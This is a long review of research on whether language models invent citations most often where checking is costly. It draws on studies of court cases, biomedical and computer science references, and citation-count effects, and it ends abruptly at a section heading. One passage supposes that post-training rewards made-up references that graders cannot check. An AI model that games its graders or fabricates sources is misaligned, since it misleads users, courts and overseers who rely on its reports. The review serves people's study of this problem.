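# Do language models fabricate most where checking is costly?

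## What counts as a fabricated source, and what checking one costs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often cite articles, books, court decisions and official documents. Some of these sources do not exist. Lawyers in New York filed invented court decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, and archivists now receive requests for records that never existed. Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email.

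Language models may fabricate sources most often where people are unlikely to check, such as in citations to obscure journals, unpublished rulings, paper archives and paywalled documents. Testing this requires separate measures of how often models fabricate sources, how often someone catches the fabrications, and how often researchers can tell an invented work from a real one that is hard to find.

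### Fabricated, misrepresented or unresolved

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist, or attaches a real title or number to a different work. For example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" is fabricated because page 348 of that volume of court decisions holds a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Complete invention seems to be more common than this kind of mixture. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes work by Ansari, who sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Two thirds were entirely invented, and 27% combined true details with false ones. The sample includes only fabrications that someone had detected.

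Misrepresentation means citing a real source for something that is not in it. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that a lawyer's brief attributed a premise and a phrase to *Ohio Valley*, a real decision that contains neither. Many writers use "hallucinated citation" for both fabrication and misrepresentation. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay calls fabricated sources "ghost references" and misrepresentation "citation unfaithfulness".

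A citation is unresolved if a check could neither confirm it nor show that it was fabricated. When LawSites (2025) tested a citation checker for lawyers, the tool returned the message "Citation not found in database" both for cases the reviewer had made up and for real cases that had only a number from Westlaw, a subscription legal database.

Researchers use different rules to decide when an unresolved citation counts as fabricated. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a citation as hallucinated when no authoritative scholarly source matches all its essential details, such as title, authors, venue and year. That rule could count a real pamphlet as fabricated if no database records it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, also requires the bibliographic details to be verifiably false. This stricter rule is safer for a question about hard-to-find sources, though it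 misses any fabrication that nobody can prove false.

### How a model writes a reference

A language model learns to predict text from a large body of writing, and in the process it learns what references look like, such as which surnames go with which subjects, how journals abbreviate their names, and what volume numbers are plausible. When a user asks for a source, the model generates a likely continuation piece by piece, without looking it up. Futurism quotes an explanation that such systems work from "statistical patterns, and may therefore produce invented catalogue numbers".

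Retrieval changes this because the system looks up documents while it answers. Tay describes one design that nearly rules out fabricated citations. The database gives each passage an identifier, the model writes only the identifier, and an ordinary program confirms that the identifier belongs to a retrieved document before replacing it with the full reference. The model never writes an author or title itself, though it can still misdescribe the passage. Searching the open web protects less well, because the web already contains invented references that other people have cited.

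### One citation, five checks

A brief filed in a federal appeals court before chatbots were in common use contains a citation that, slightly shortened, reads:

> Alamar Ranch, LLC v. County of Boise, 2010 WL 1727844, *5 (D. Idaho 2010)

The citation gives the case name, Westlaw's own document number, a page in Westlaw's numbering, and the court and year. It is genuine and refers to *Alamar Ranch, LLC v. County of Boise* (2010), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho in a suit over a permit for a youth treatment center. The brief cited it for the point that a "reasonable accommodation" in housing law must benefit the disabled and not merely "the requester". A reasonable accommodation is a change to the usual rules so that disabled people have an equal chance at housing.

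In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave this passage to an automated checker running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The checker could search the open web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Its published log shows which steps took the most work. The paper also lists five legal citation errors, which correspond to the five checks below.

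Searches for the decision on CourtListener, by name and by docket number (the court's own file number), found nothing, and three lookups of the Westlaw number failed. Web searches found the lawsuit's docket and a newspaper story about the verdict, which showed that the dispute was real but did not confirm the ruling. Only a search for the sentence the brief had paraphrased found the ruling itself, in a free PDF on a federal government website. The log lists eleven searches and lookups for this one citation.

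Money was not the obstacle to checking here, and for a single federal ruling it often isn't. PACER, the federal courts' records system, charges ten cents a page, up to $3 a document, and charges for searches even when they find nothing. But judicial opinions on it are free, and users owe nothing until their charges pass $30 in a quarter, according to the fee schedule of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of California. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 a query, according to Liu and colleagues.

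Only a Westlaw lookup can directly confirm that the case name matches the Westlaw number, because Westlaw assigned the number. The checker inferred a match because the case number and date on the PDF agreed with the brief, which is good evidence but weaker than a lookup. For decisions in reporters, the printed series of court decisions, this check is usually quick and free. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* covers about 18 million citations.

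A pinpoint citation, or pincite, gives the exact page that supports a claim. The brief cites page 5, using Westlaw's page numbers, while the sentence is on page 11 of the court's own PDF. The PDF doesn't show Westlaw's numbers, so the checker couldn't confirm the page without a subscription. Pincites to printed reporters can also be hard to check, because official page numbers arrive only with the bound volume, long after the court posts its decision. Harvard's free scans of these volumes end in 2018, and Free Law Project (2026) is scanning later ones to fill the gap. Free Law Project (2013) also added page markers to more than 1.5 million new opinions and to much of its older collection, so Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that public collections lack official page numbers altogether.

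Checking whether a quotation is exact takes seconds with the full text open. The judge wrote of "the personal gain of a developer", but the brief has "requester" instead of "developer". That would be a misquotation inside quotation marks, but the brief used none, and the checker accepted the words as a paraphrase.

The checker thought the source supported the claim. A lawyer on the other side might disagree, since a "requester" could be a disabled tenant asking on their own behalf, and the judge was writing about developers. The sentence also rests on an earlier appeals decision, *Sanghvi v. Claremont*, which a careful reader would want to read. The judge also left the accommodation question to a jury. Weighing these points takes legal training as well as the text. Slaw's *Hallucinated References, Government Reports, and Managing Your Citations* says that in research generally, confirming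 that a source says what a writer claims takes longer than confirming that it exists.

A companion article by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, separates checks of existence and names, which database lookups can handle, from the other checks, which require the opinion's text. *Alamar Ranch* doesn't fit that division neatly, because the text was free but checking the number and the page required a subscription. Checking cost is therefore the time, money, access and expertise needed to complete all five checks.

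### Showing that something does not exist

Searchers can stop once they find a good match for a real work, but they have no clear point at which to give up on an invented one, because each failure may mean only that they looked in the wrong place. A librarian quoted in beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* tries the library's own catalogue, then the global catalogue WorldCat, and starts to get suspicious if neither lists the item. Even then, it could be a zine or a broadcast that nobody catalogued. Archival records may exist in only one copy, and Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that her staff have a much harder time ruling out these unique documents.

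A failed search is stronger evidence of fabrication when the database has high index coverage, meaning that it contains a large share of the real works of that kind. Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 distinct citations from briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them, about 10%. If 50 of 1,000 citations were fabricated, lookups at that coverage would fail for all 50 and for about 97 of the 950 real ones, so only about a third of the failures would be fabrications. If the database held just half of the real works, 475 real citations would fail too, and fewer than one failure in ten would be a fabrication. An auditor who counted every failure as a fabrication would then report a rate of 52.5% when the true rate was 5%.

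If a share *f* of the cited sources is fabricated, a lookup finds a share *c* of the real ones (its coverage), and fabricated sources never produce a match, then the probability that a source that fails the lookup is fabricated is *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)).

A Google Scholar record does not always mean that a paper exists. Google Scholar creates stub records for some works that it knows only from other papers' bibliographies, and Tay describes a non-existent paper whose stub had collected 43 citations. When the free version of ChatGPT was asked about the paper, its answer described the paper as real and pointed to a journal's web page that had cited it.

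### Four things "hard to check" can mean

The phrase "where checking is costly" conflates obscurity, paywalls, offline storage and absence from indexes. Obscurity is how little other people cite or discuss a source, regardless of how easy it is to access. Researchers usually measure it by citation count. A famous book may exist only in print, and a little-cited paper may be free online. A landmark article in a subscription journal is behind a paywall but listed in every index. The *Alamar Ranch* ruling was free to download but missing from CourtListener. Harvard's free collection of American case law also has gaps. According to the Caselaw Access Project's *What data do we have?*, it leaves out most lower-court decisions, as well as recent cases that states such as Illinois and New Mexico publish officially in digital form.

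These properties should affect a model differently. Thousands of other texts may mention the famous printed book, so a model could get its author and title right and still invent the contents of page 212. A source's absence from an index may prevent a person from checking it but make no difference to the model.

Some kinds of source combine several of the four, such as legislative history, the documents that lawmakers produce while making a law (committee reports, hearings and debates, for example). One such document is the House Judiciary Committee's 1988 report on the amendments that extended the Fair Housing Act, the statute at issue in *Alamar Ranch*, to people with disabilities. To check a claim about such a report, a reader must find the right document and page and know whether the passage concerns the version of the bill that became law.

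Grey literature consists of reports, theses, working papers and official documents issued outside commercial publishing. These documents can cite fabricated sources as well as be fabricated themselves. For example, Slaw relays press findings that Deloitte's $1.6 million report on health-care staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cited research articles that do not exist, at least two of them under the names of real researchers.

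### Three claims inside the question

If language models fabricate hard-to-check sources most often, the simplest explanation is that those sources are rare in the training data. A famous paper's title and authors appear there many times, but an obscure paper's may appear once or never, so the model generates something plausible instead. If that is the cause, fabrication should rise with obscurity even among sources that anyone can open for free.

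Another claim is that models fabricate sources because training rewards citations nobody checks. After a model has learned to predict text, developers post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automated graders rate highly. A grader who cannot open a source cannot easily mark it down as invented, so a made-up reference to a paywalled report might be rated as highly as a real one. If the difficulty of checking itself causes fabrication in this way, two equally obscure sources, one free and one paywalled, should show different rates of fabrication.

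The concentration may also be only an artifact of how people catch and count fabrications. Suppose a model invents references at the same rate everywhere. If authors recognize and delete fake Supreme Court cases but let fake trial-court orders through, the documents they publish will contain mostly hard-to-check fabrications. Something like this happens in practice. A psychologist whose paper contained false references told Retraction Watch that during drafting she had kept some unverified ones "in case some of these were real but hard to find".

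Later detection filters the evidence again, in the opposite direction, because the fakes that are easiest to check are the easiest to expose. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says of American court cases that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". Testing whether models fabricate most where checking is costly requires references collected directly from a model, before any author has pruned them, and enough access to determine whether nearly all of them are real.

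## Tests on scientific and medical references

Researchers who collect references directly from a model cannot sort the fabricated ones by obscurity or accessibility, because a paper that does not exist has no citation count, paywall or index entry. Most get around this by asking for references on several topics, or of several kinds, and comparing the fabrication rates. This varies obscurity only indirectly, since a little-studied topic may still have a few famous papers. Others ask the model for the details of real papers with known citation counts. This varies obscurity directly, but it measures how well the model recalls papers rather than how often it fabricates references.

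### Three disorders, six reviews

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. Major depressive disorder is widely known and heavily researched. Binge eating disorder gets less attention, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with slight or imagined flaws in one's appearance, gets less still. For each disorder, the model wrote one general overview and one specialized review of digital treatments. The researchers requested about 2,000 words and at least 20 citations from peer-reviewed sources for each review.

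The researchers looked up all 176 citations in Google Scholar and, if that failed, in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat. If they still couldn't find a citation, they browsed the journal issue where it should have appeared. They accepted a citation as real if a publication closely matched its title and authors, even if the volume or page numbers were wrong. By that rule, 35 citations (19.9%) were fabricated. The rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

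Split by review, the fabrications look less orderly:

| Disorder | General overview | Digital treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

More than 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression, roughly a dozen have tested them for binge eating disorder, and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. Yet the digital review on body dysmorphic disorder had about half the fabrication rate of the digital review on binge eating disorder, and a lower rate than the general overview of body dysmorphic disorder. If a thin literature causes fabrication, it should have had the highest rate of the six reviews.

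GPT-4o wrote only one text per cell, so such reversals are hard to interpret. The difference between the three disorders passes a standard significance test (P = .001), but the test treats the 176 citations as independent. Citations in the same text are not independent, because a model that starts inventing authors and journals may keep doing so. It is safer to treat the experiment as six observations, one per text. Depression still had the lowest rate in both columns.

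The real citations show the same pattern, with 41 of 64 error-free for depression, 26 of 43 for binge eating disorder and 10 of 34 for body dysmorphic disorder. (The abstract gives 20 of 34 for the last, but the results and the table give 10.) The general overview of body dysmorphic disorder again did worse than the specialized review, with 3 of 21 error-free compared with 7 of 13.

A later test suggests how much results from a single session can vary. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, turned off web search and asked three models for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. Averaged over the models, the rate ranged from 6.7% on managing blood pressure after a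 brain hemorrhage to 50% on multimodal monitoring.

But different topics were hard for different models. On dangerously raised pressure inside the skull, GPT-5.3 invented seven of its ten references and Grok-4 invented none. On eight of the other nine topics, Grok-4 invented more than GPT-5.3. If a topic's obscurity were the main cause of fabrication, the topics should at least rank similarly for both models. However, each figure is based on ten references from one session, so chance could explain much of this difference. Chance could also explain much of the result in any single cell of Linardon and colleagues' table.

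### Books, articles and chapters

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers on subjects suited to first-year college students, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. They then searched for the 636 works cited and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%. Those totals are now out of date, but they also broke the results down by type of publication, which is relevant to whether models fabricate sources that are hard to open.

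GPT-4 fabricated 8% of the 126 books it cited, 18% of the 255 articles and 70% of the 23 book chapters. GPT-3.5 also fabricated a smaller share of books (23%) than of articles (73%).

Obscurity fits this pattern of fabrication better than offline storage does. Both models invented articles more often than books, even though many articles are free online and many books exist only in print or for sale. GPT-4's rates for books and chapters also differed widely, although a chapter is as accessible as the book that contains it. Other texts name books more often than chapters. A book's title appears in library catalogues, reviews, shop listings and reading lists, whereas a chapter's title may appear only in one table of contents and a handful of bibliographies.

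This result does not rule out difficulty of checking as an explanation, because confirming that a book exists takes one search in WorldCat or on Amazon, while chapters are harder to confirm because fewer databases list them individually. The search may therefore have missed a few real chapters, which would have inflated the chapter figure. About four in five of GPT-4's fabricated chapters were attributed to real books, which would mislead a hurried checker.

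The sample is also small. Sixteen of the 23 chapters (70%) were fabricated, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 84%. Even 50% is well above the rate for articles. However, the test may have been easy for books, because broad student topics lead to classics. The works cited included Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*. A model asked for ordinary academic monographs might do worse.

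### Fields and dates

Language models still often invent references when they cannot search. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models to supply it. They counted a response as fabricated if the title it gave matched nothing in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. The combined rate for the five models first released in 2026 was 35.3%.

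Which model has the lowest fabrication rate depends on how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses, and 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined, fabricated 13.0%. A model can therefore lower its fabrication rate by recalling more papers or by declining more often, and a comparison between easy and hard sources would need to record both.

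The passages came from ten areas, from cardiology to public health, but Topaz and colleagues compared models, not areas or the age and fame of the papers. Their analysis measures how often current models fabricate references, but not where they do so most. It does suggest that models are not simply repeating existing fabrications. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself a published fabrication, and the models' answers bore little resemblance to it.

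*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compares fields. Ten mid-sized and smaller models produced 69,557 citations, which Naser checked against three scholarly databases. The share with no match was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes the differences to training data, because AI papers fill the preprint servers and blogs on which developers train models, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals with small readerships. That may well be right, but it means the engineering papers are both more obscure and more often behind a paywall, and we cannot tell from a comparison of fields which of the two matters.

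Naser estimates that 58.3% of the unmatched citations were probably real papers whose details narrowly missed the matching threshold. If those count as real, the overall rate falls from about 42% to about 17%. The field rates use the stricter threshold, so the 50.1% for structural engineering includes garbled titles of real papers as well as invented ones, and garbling may also rise with obscurity.

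Comparisons of specialties within medicine tend to show the same pattern, with exceptions. Suppadungsuk, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature*, asked GPT-3.5 for references in twelve areas of kidney medicine, and 31% of the 610 it gave were fabricated. The share of references correct in every detail was 62% in general nephrology and zero in peritoneal dialysis. However, Linardon and colleagues describe an earlier test of GPT-3.5 across broader disciplines, in which Mugaanyi and colleagues found no significant difference between the natural sciences and the humanities. The fabrication rate was 27.3% in one group and 23.4% in the other.

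The widest spread between fields is within computer science. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 computer science subfields and extracted 331,809 citations. Averaged over the models, the share the researchers could not trace ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. Some of this spread comes from the prompts. Grok 4 failed on every citation in artificial intelligence, surely one of the best-documented subjects on the web, because it had mostly combined pieces of the example papers in the prompt.

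Xu and colleagues also sorted the citations by year. They could not trace 27.6% of the references dated 2000 and 98.75% of those dated 2025. The date on an invented reference is also invented, so a model that tends to give its fabrications recent dates would produce the same pattern however well it remembered recent papers. The figures are therefore not strong evidence that models fail on new papers, which few people have cited yet.

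Naser avoids that difficulty by setting the period in the prompt. The failure rate was 74.1% for requests for significant advances from 2020 to 2025 and 55.0% for requests for the most important and influential papers on a topic. All ten models did worse on the recent papers. (Both figures are above the overall rate, perhaps because that rate includes prompts that gave the model a list of papers to choose from.) Some recent papers may have appeared after a model was trained, so this comparison does not separate obscure papers from papers the model never saw.

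### The pull of open access

Of the references that Naser could confirm, 77% to 92% were open access, depending on the model, compared with the 50% to 55% that Naser gives as typical of published research. The confirmed references were also heavily cited, with median citation counts ranging from about 360 to more than 1,100, in fields where the median paper has between 50 and 100.

The figures don't show that paywalls cause fabrication. They cover only works that exist, so they can't be used to compare fabrication rates for paywalled and free papers. Free papers may also gather more citations and more discussion online, in which case the models could be favoring well-known papers rather than free ones.

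A small check by medical librarians found a weaker tendency toward open-access papers. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, the librarians tried to verify 162 references from a GPT-4 tool. They verified 60, of which 35 were open access. The other 102 are best treated as unresolved.

The librarians had not asked for references, but the tool often supplied them. That conflicts with Naser's conclusion that models fabricate citations only when someone requests them. Naser based this on a control condition in which the models produced no citations in 3,030 responses, but the control prompt told them not to cite anything.

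Naser also found that titles named by only one model matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles named by three or more. Naser proposes using agreement between models as an easy way to filter out fabrications. This would work well for landmark papers, but a real, little-known paper that only one model recalled would look just like a fabrication.

### Citation counts

All of these tests compare topics, fields, dates or kinds of work. Three others use citation counts, which come closer to measuring obscurity itself.

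Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked the 100 results by hand. Nineteen did not exist. For the other 81, how closely the model's reference matched the true one had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. The model reproduced references almost word for word for papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations.

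Niimi also reports that references in the more-cited half of the sample scored higher for accuracy. That comparison covers all 100 references, including the nineteen fabricated ones, which cannot have citations and so would fall in the lower half. The correlation among real papers is more reliable, but the model produced that list of papers and would tend to include ones it had memorized.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, removed that choice. They drew 9,108 papers from eight sciences, spread over thirteen bands of citation counts, and gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the title and year of each. The models had to name the authors, without web search. If *M* is the number of authors a model names correctly, *H* the number of wrong names it adds and *U* the number of real authors it leaves out, the error rate for a paper is

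(*H* + *U*) / (*M* + *H* + *U*).

If a model names the first author of a three-author paper correctly and invents the other two, then *M* = 1, *H* = 2 and *U* = 2, and the error rate is 80%.

For papers with at most two citations, the average error rate was above 98% for all three models. It fell steadily as citations rose, to about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the most-cited band. The relationship held in all 24 combinations of model and field, and was weakest in materials science and strongest in computer science.

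Famous papers might differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as having longer author lists. Zhong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that held the number of authors, title length, year and field constant. Each doubling of citations still cut the odds of error by 34% to 36%. Going from 10 citations to 1,000 takes about 6.6 doublings. At 35% per doubling, the odds fall to about 6% of their original value (0.65^6.6), which would lower an error rate of 90% to about 34%.

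Most papers are at the low-citation end of this curve, where models do worst. In the collection of 1.92 million papers from which the researchers drew their sample, the median paper has seven citations and 37% have two or fewer. The researchers also searched two open training corpora for the papers' titles and first authors. Papers with few citations hardly ever appeared, while those with more than 128 appeared much more often. Citation count is therefore a reasonable proxy for how often a paper appeared in a model's training data.

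This is the strongest evidence so far that obscurity matters, but the task is narrower than citing, because the papers all exist and the errors are wrong names on a real title. The prompt also gave the models no way to say they didn't know. Given that option, a model like Claude Opus 4.8, which declined half of Topaz and colleagues' prompts, might have declined many of these. Models also get author lists wrong in ordinary references. Among the references that Topaz and colleagues could match to a real paper with a working identifier, only about half had the right authors, and the usual error was a correct first author followed by invented ones.

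A second experiment tested whether the models had learned anything about the obscure papers. Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the correct author list for each title from four options. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. They conclude that the model mostly has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it. The result may show less than that, since a model could pick the right list because one surname fits the subject, without remembering the paper. When the researchers replaced an author in the wrong lists with a real collaborator of the first author, the score fell but stayed far above chance.

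They also examined two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The models' internal activity just before the first word of an answer predicted about 60% of the variation in (log) citation counts, compared with 13% for the wording of the title. Suppressing that signal made a model fail on papers it otherwise got right. So the signal reflects something close to a paper's fame, and developers might be able to use it to make models decline more often.

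In *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models 900 questions, in nine languages, about the contents of computational linguistics papers. Wrong answers were no more common for less-cited papers in any language. But all the papers had won awards, so none was very obscure, and most of the models were small.

The null result may also arise because citations of a paper repeat its authors and title but rarely its findings. A high citation count might then protect against fabrication much more than against misrepresentation. Neither Sinha and colleagues nor anyone else cited here set out to test this.

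None of these experiments compares free and paywalled papers with similar citation counts. Someone could do this with Zhong and colleagues' sample by looking up which of the 9,108 papers are free to read and comparing the two groups within each citation band.

### When the model can search

Web search narrows the accuracy gap between famous and obscure papers but doesn't close it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the complete reference. All three models could search the web and did so in 97% of cases. Overall, they got 92.7% of the bibliographic details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for papers with few citations and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

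The prompts named real papers, so the models had little opportunity to invent one. Most of the errors were omissions, and only 1.8% of the details were pure invention. The errors still make references harder to check, because a missing or wrong DOI (the permanent identifier publishers assign to an article) removes the quickest way to confirm a reference. A wrong DOI can also lead readers to trust a reference they shouldn't. In Linardon and colleagues' test, 33 of the fabricated citations came with a DOI, and 21 of those led to a real but unrelated article.

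Rao and Callison-Burch's design separates obscurity from newness better than the field comparisons do. The little-cited papers and the recent ones mostly had similar citation counts, close to zero, yet accuracy was 17 points lower for the recent ones. Training cannot fully explain this gap, because AI papers from 2025 and 2026 all came after GPT-5's knowledge cutoff of October 2024, yet the model got 59.7% of the details right for the 2025 papers and 34.6% for the 2026 papers. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the difference to search services that had not yet indexed the newest papers.

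When a model searches, a source missing from an index is harder for the model to find and harder for a person to check. Errors would therefore be more common where checking is harder, even if neither caused the other. Better search weakens this link. Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of the details right for recent papers, while the other two models got about 55% right.

Paywalls might have the same effect, but the evidence is mixed. Medicine had the lowest accuracy of the four fields tested, at 77.7%. Rao and Callison-Burch's own retrieval tool also failed most often there, which they blame on paywalls. But materials science, where many leading journals also charge for access, tied for the highest accuracy at 86.8%. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute medicine's lower accuracy to volume, issue and page numbers, which vary from one medical database to another.

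All 931 papers came from 40 prominent journals and conferences, including *The Lancet* and *Physical Review Letters*. Even the least cited paper is far easier to find than a thesis or a local health report. The drop from famous to obscure sources could be much steeper outside that set.

Xu and colleagues, however, ran their 13 models with and without search and found no consistent effect on how many of the cited references they could trace. Their prompts asked for lists of papers on a subject, while Rao and Callison-Burch's gave the model a specific paper to find. A search engine can look up a known title more easily, and the two tests also used different models.

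### Whether real sources support medical claims

Someone with medical training has to read the source to check whether a medical claim misrepresents it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, described in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, to avoid most of that work. It writes medical questions, collects a model's answers and the sources they cite, breaks each answer into single statements, and uses a language model to judge whether the sources support each statement.

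An early version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), drew 1,200 questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic's site, Reddit and UpToDate, a reference service for doctors. An automated system judged the references and matched the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, reported that the doctors agreed with one another less often than that. The researchers used the system to check more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources from five leading models, and found that most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources.

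A system like this needs the text of each source. It can grade a free web page in seconds, but for a paywalled article it may have only an abstract or nothing at all. Its results are therefore most informative about the sources that readers could also have opened themselves.

A much smaller test had the same bias toward accessible sources. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT as a Patient Education Tool* examined 30 references in ChatGPT's answers to common questions about prostate cancer. The researchers could not locate two, and four of the answers had one or two citations that did not directly support the text. Of the 30 references, 26 were to reputable government organizations and only two were to scientific papers. Misrepresentation was thus fairly uncommon for public web pages for patients, but the test included too few journal articles for a comparison.

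## Tests on case law

American case law has better measures of obscurity than most fields of science. The federal courts form a hierarchy, with 94 district courts at the bottom, 13 courts of appeals (the circuits) above them, and the Supreme Court at the top. Judges constantly cite earlier decisions, so researchers can count how often later courts have relied on a case. Access also varies, since anyone can read a Supreme Court opinion for free, while many trial-court orders, such as *Alamar Ranch*, carry only a number from Westlaw or its rival Lexis.

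An invented case, like an invented paper, has no citation count, but its citation still names a court and usually a reporter. Researchers can therefore sort fabricated cases by the court that supposedly decided them and by what a reader would need to check them.

### Fourteen questions about real cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, drew 5,000 published cases at random from each of the three levels of federal court, balanced across years and, for the lower courts, across regions. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 fourteen kinds of question about these cases. All four models are long out of date, and so are the overall error rates, but the differences between kinds of case are still relevant.

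The easiest questions were about facts from the top of an opinion, such as the court, the citation and the judge who wrote it. For harder ones, the model had to say whether the court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision, provide a quotation, or name an earlier case that the opinion cites. The hardest included questions about the central holding, which is the legal rule that the decision establishes.

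The researchers had an answer key for nine of the fourteen tasks, and the error rate was the share of answers that did not match it. The few times a model declined to answer did not count as errors. The other five tasks, including the central holding, had no key, so the researchers asked each question twice, with the model set to vary its answers, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but this method misses mistakes that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

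That minimum can be far too low. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers about central holdings by hand in Westlaw. They chose answers that had passed the contradiction test where they could, and 115 of the 300 had passed, but only 42 were correct.

On the tasks with an answer key, the models were wrong between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. Little of this is fabrication as defined here, because the questions concerned real cases. The closest task to fabrication asked for the citation of a named case, where a wrong answer attaches a real name to the wrong number. The other tasks measure how well a model knows a case it might cite, much as Zhong and colleagues' test of author names did for scientific papers. The models did best when asked whether a case exists, but partly because they tended to say yes even about fake cases.

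All four models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases. Some of that difference arises because the answers are easier to guess for higher courts. The question about which court decided a case includes the case's citation, and a citation to the *U.S. Reports* identifies the Supreme Court because that series contains only its decisions. A citation to the *Federal Reporter* leaves 13 possible courts, and one to the *Federal Supplement* leaves 94. Dahl and colleagues describe the same ordering across their tasks, so easier guessing is probably only part of the explanation.

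Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and also did well on the Second, which covers New York. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. Dahl and colleagues call this counterintuitive and do not explain it. One possible explanation is that the circuit's reputation rests on a few important rulings, while a random sample contains mostly ordinary ones.

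Comparing Supreme Court cases with one another better separates the effect of obscurity from that of access. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by PageRank, a score that counts how often other cases cite a decision and gives more weight to citations from heavily cited cases. Models made fewer errors on more prominent cases. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell most sharply above the 90th percentile, so being somewhat better known made little difference for cases of middling prominence. Zhong and colleagues found a steadier decline in errors for papers.

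All of these opinions are free to read and in every legal database, so obscurity raised the error rate without any barrier to access. This fits the explanation that models know less about obscure cases. It does not quite rule out an effect of checking during training, because a grader with legal training might spot a mistake about a landmark case from memory but would have to look up a minor one.

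Error rates also varied with the age of the case. The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 1969 and the most on the oldest and newest. As with recent papers, the effects of age and obscurity are hard to separate.

When the models misidentified an opinion's author, they often named the same few justices. Llama 2 tended to name Joseph Story, who wrote the *Amistad* opinion, and PaLM 2 tended to name John McLean, best known for his dissent in *Dred Scott*. So an error about an obscure case can consist of details from better-known ones.

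The models' confidence was also a poor guide to which answers to check. All four were overconfident, and their confidence scores matched their accuracy less well for the lower courts, where they made the most mistakes. GPT-4 was the most accurate but had a larger average gap between confidence and accuracy than GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2.

### Errors that remain when the database is at hand

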